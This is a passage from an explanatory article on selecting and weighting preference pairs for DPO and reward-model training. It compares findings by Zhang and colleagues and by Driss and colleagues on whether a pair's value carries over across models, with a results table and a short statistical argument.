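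The second piece of evidence compares selections made for each model with fixed selections made by an outside judge. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of selection added to the AlpacaEval win rate over training on all the pairs. All the models were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Language model | Chosen by GPT-4's scores | Chosen by an outside reward model | Chosen for this model |
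|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.7 | +5.4 | +8.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | +5.5 | +7.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | +0.1 | +3.9 | +9.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | +4.8 | +4.7 | +10.3 |
| Pythia 410M | +6.3 | +7.1 | +11.7 |

Selection by GPT-4's scores helped three of the models and made no difference to the other two. Zhang and colleagues point out that it sometimes made results worse. For Qwen3 8B, the win rate on another test, Vicuna-Bench, fell from 62.1% to 52.2%. But that test has only 80 questions, so the standard error of each win rate could be as much as 5.6 points.

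The middle column complicates their conclusion, because an outside reward model chose those pairs without reference to the model in training, and its choices helped all five models. Some pairs must therefore be better or worse for models in general. Pairs selected for each model helped more, but that selection also used a labelled target set. Adding the target pairs to the training data gave no consistent improvement, so the extra labels alone don't explain the gain. The labels could still have helped identify pairs that are good for any model. Training Qwen on the pairs chosen for Llama, and Llama on those chosen for Qwen, would test this directly.

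In this method, the choice of target pairs mattered less than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the target labels, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback prompts fell from 84.0% to 79.0%, still above the 77.6% from training on all the data. One of the two scores used to select data, the implicit margin, doesn't use the target set.

### Weights that carry over to larger models

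Driss and colleagues tested whether values from a small model can help train a larger one. They learned data weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, using 45,000 human pairs from Arena and 5,000 STEM pairs. They froze these weights and used them to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass through the data. At every size, the weighted model had a lower loss on the STEM test set than a model trained on the same pairs without weights.

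This worked both with a separate weight for each pair and with the rule that predicts weights from the text. The rule also worked on the full set of 155,577 human pairs, most of which were not used to fit it. A developer can therefore do the compute-intensive step of learning the weights on a model one-fourteenth the size of the final one.

The rule's success on new pairs is further evidence that part of a pair's value doesn't depend on the details of one model. The rule's only inputs are the prompt and the two responses, so its output can't depend on how well a particular reward model already predicts the pair. In the experiment on ranking language models, a rule learned from 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the rank correlation from 0.648 to 0.915. With a separate weight for each pair, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.925.

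The experiment uses only reward models from the Qwen2.5 family, so it doesn't show that the weights would help a Llama model. It also compares the borrowed weights only with no weights, not with weights learned directly on the 7-billion-parameter model. Those might have done much better, in which case a large part of each pair's value would still depend on the model.

### How both findings can hold

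Zhang and colleagues compared models from different families, while Driss and colleagues changed only the model's size, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues also found more agreement within a family than across families. Models in one family usually have similar designs and are trained on similar text, so many of the same pairs are probably informative for them.

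The two studies probably also measure different kinds of value. Driss and colleagues trained on general conversations from Arena and tested on science, mathematics and code. Their weights may largely reflect how relevant each pair is to the test, and a pair about code is relevant to a test on code whichever model is learning from it. Zhang and colleagues took their training and target pairs from the same dataset, so the topics differed little and the selection had to rely more on what each model had already learned.

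Finally, a pair can have opposite effects on two models even though the first model's values are useful to the second on average. Suppose that each pair's value for a model is the sum of a part common to both models and a part specific to one, and that the two parts vary equally. If the values follow a normal distribution around zero, their correlation between the models is $\rho = 0.5$. The share of pairs whose value has the same sign for both models is

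$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = \frac{2}{3}$$

so a third of the pairs help one model and harm the other. Now suppose we keep the half of the pairs with the highest values for the first model. Their average value is 0.80 standard deviations for the first model and 0.40 for the second. The second model gets half of the benefit, because the common parts add up over thousands of pairs while the specific parts mostly cancel out. Even with a correlation of 0.2, where the signs differ for 44% of the pairs, the second model would still get a fifth of the benefit.

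This calculation assumes that the values of pairs can be summed, which is doubtful for pairs that overlap. Still, it suggests that values from a small model are safer for reweighting thousands of pairs than for deciding whether a single pair is bad.
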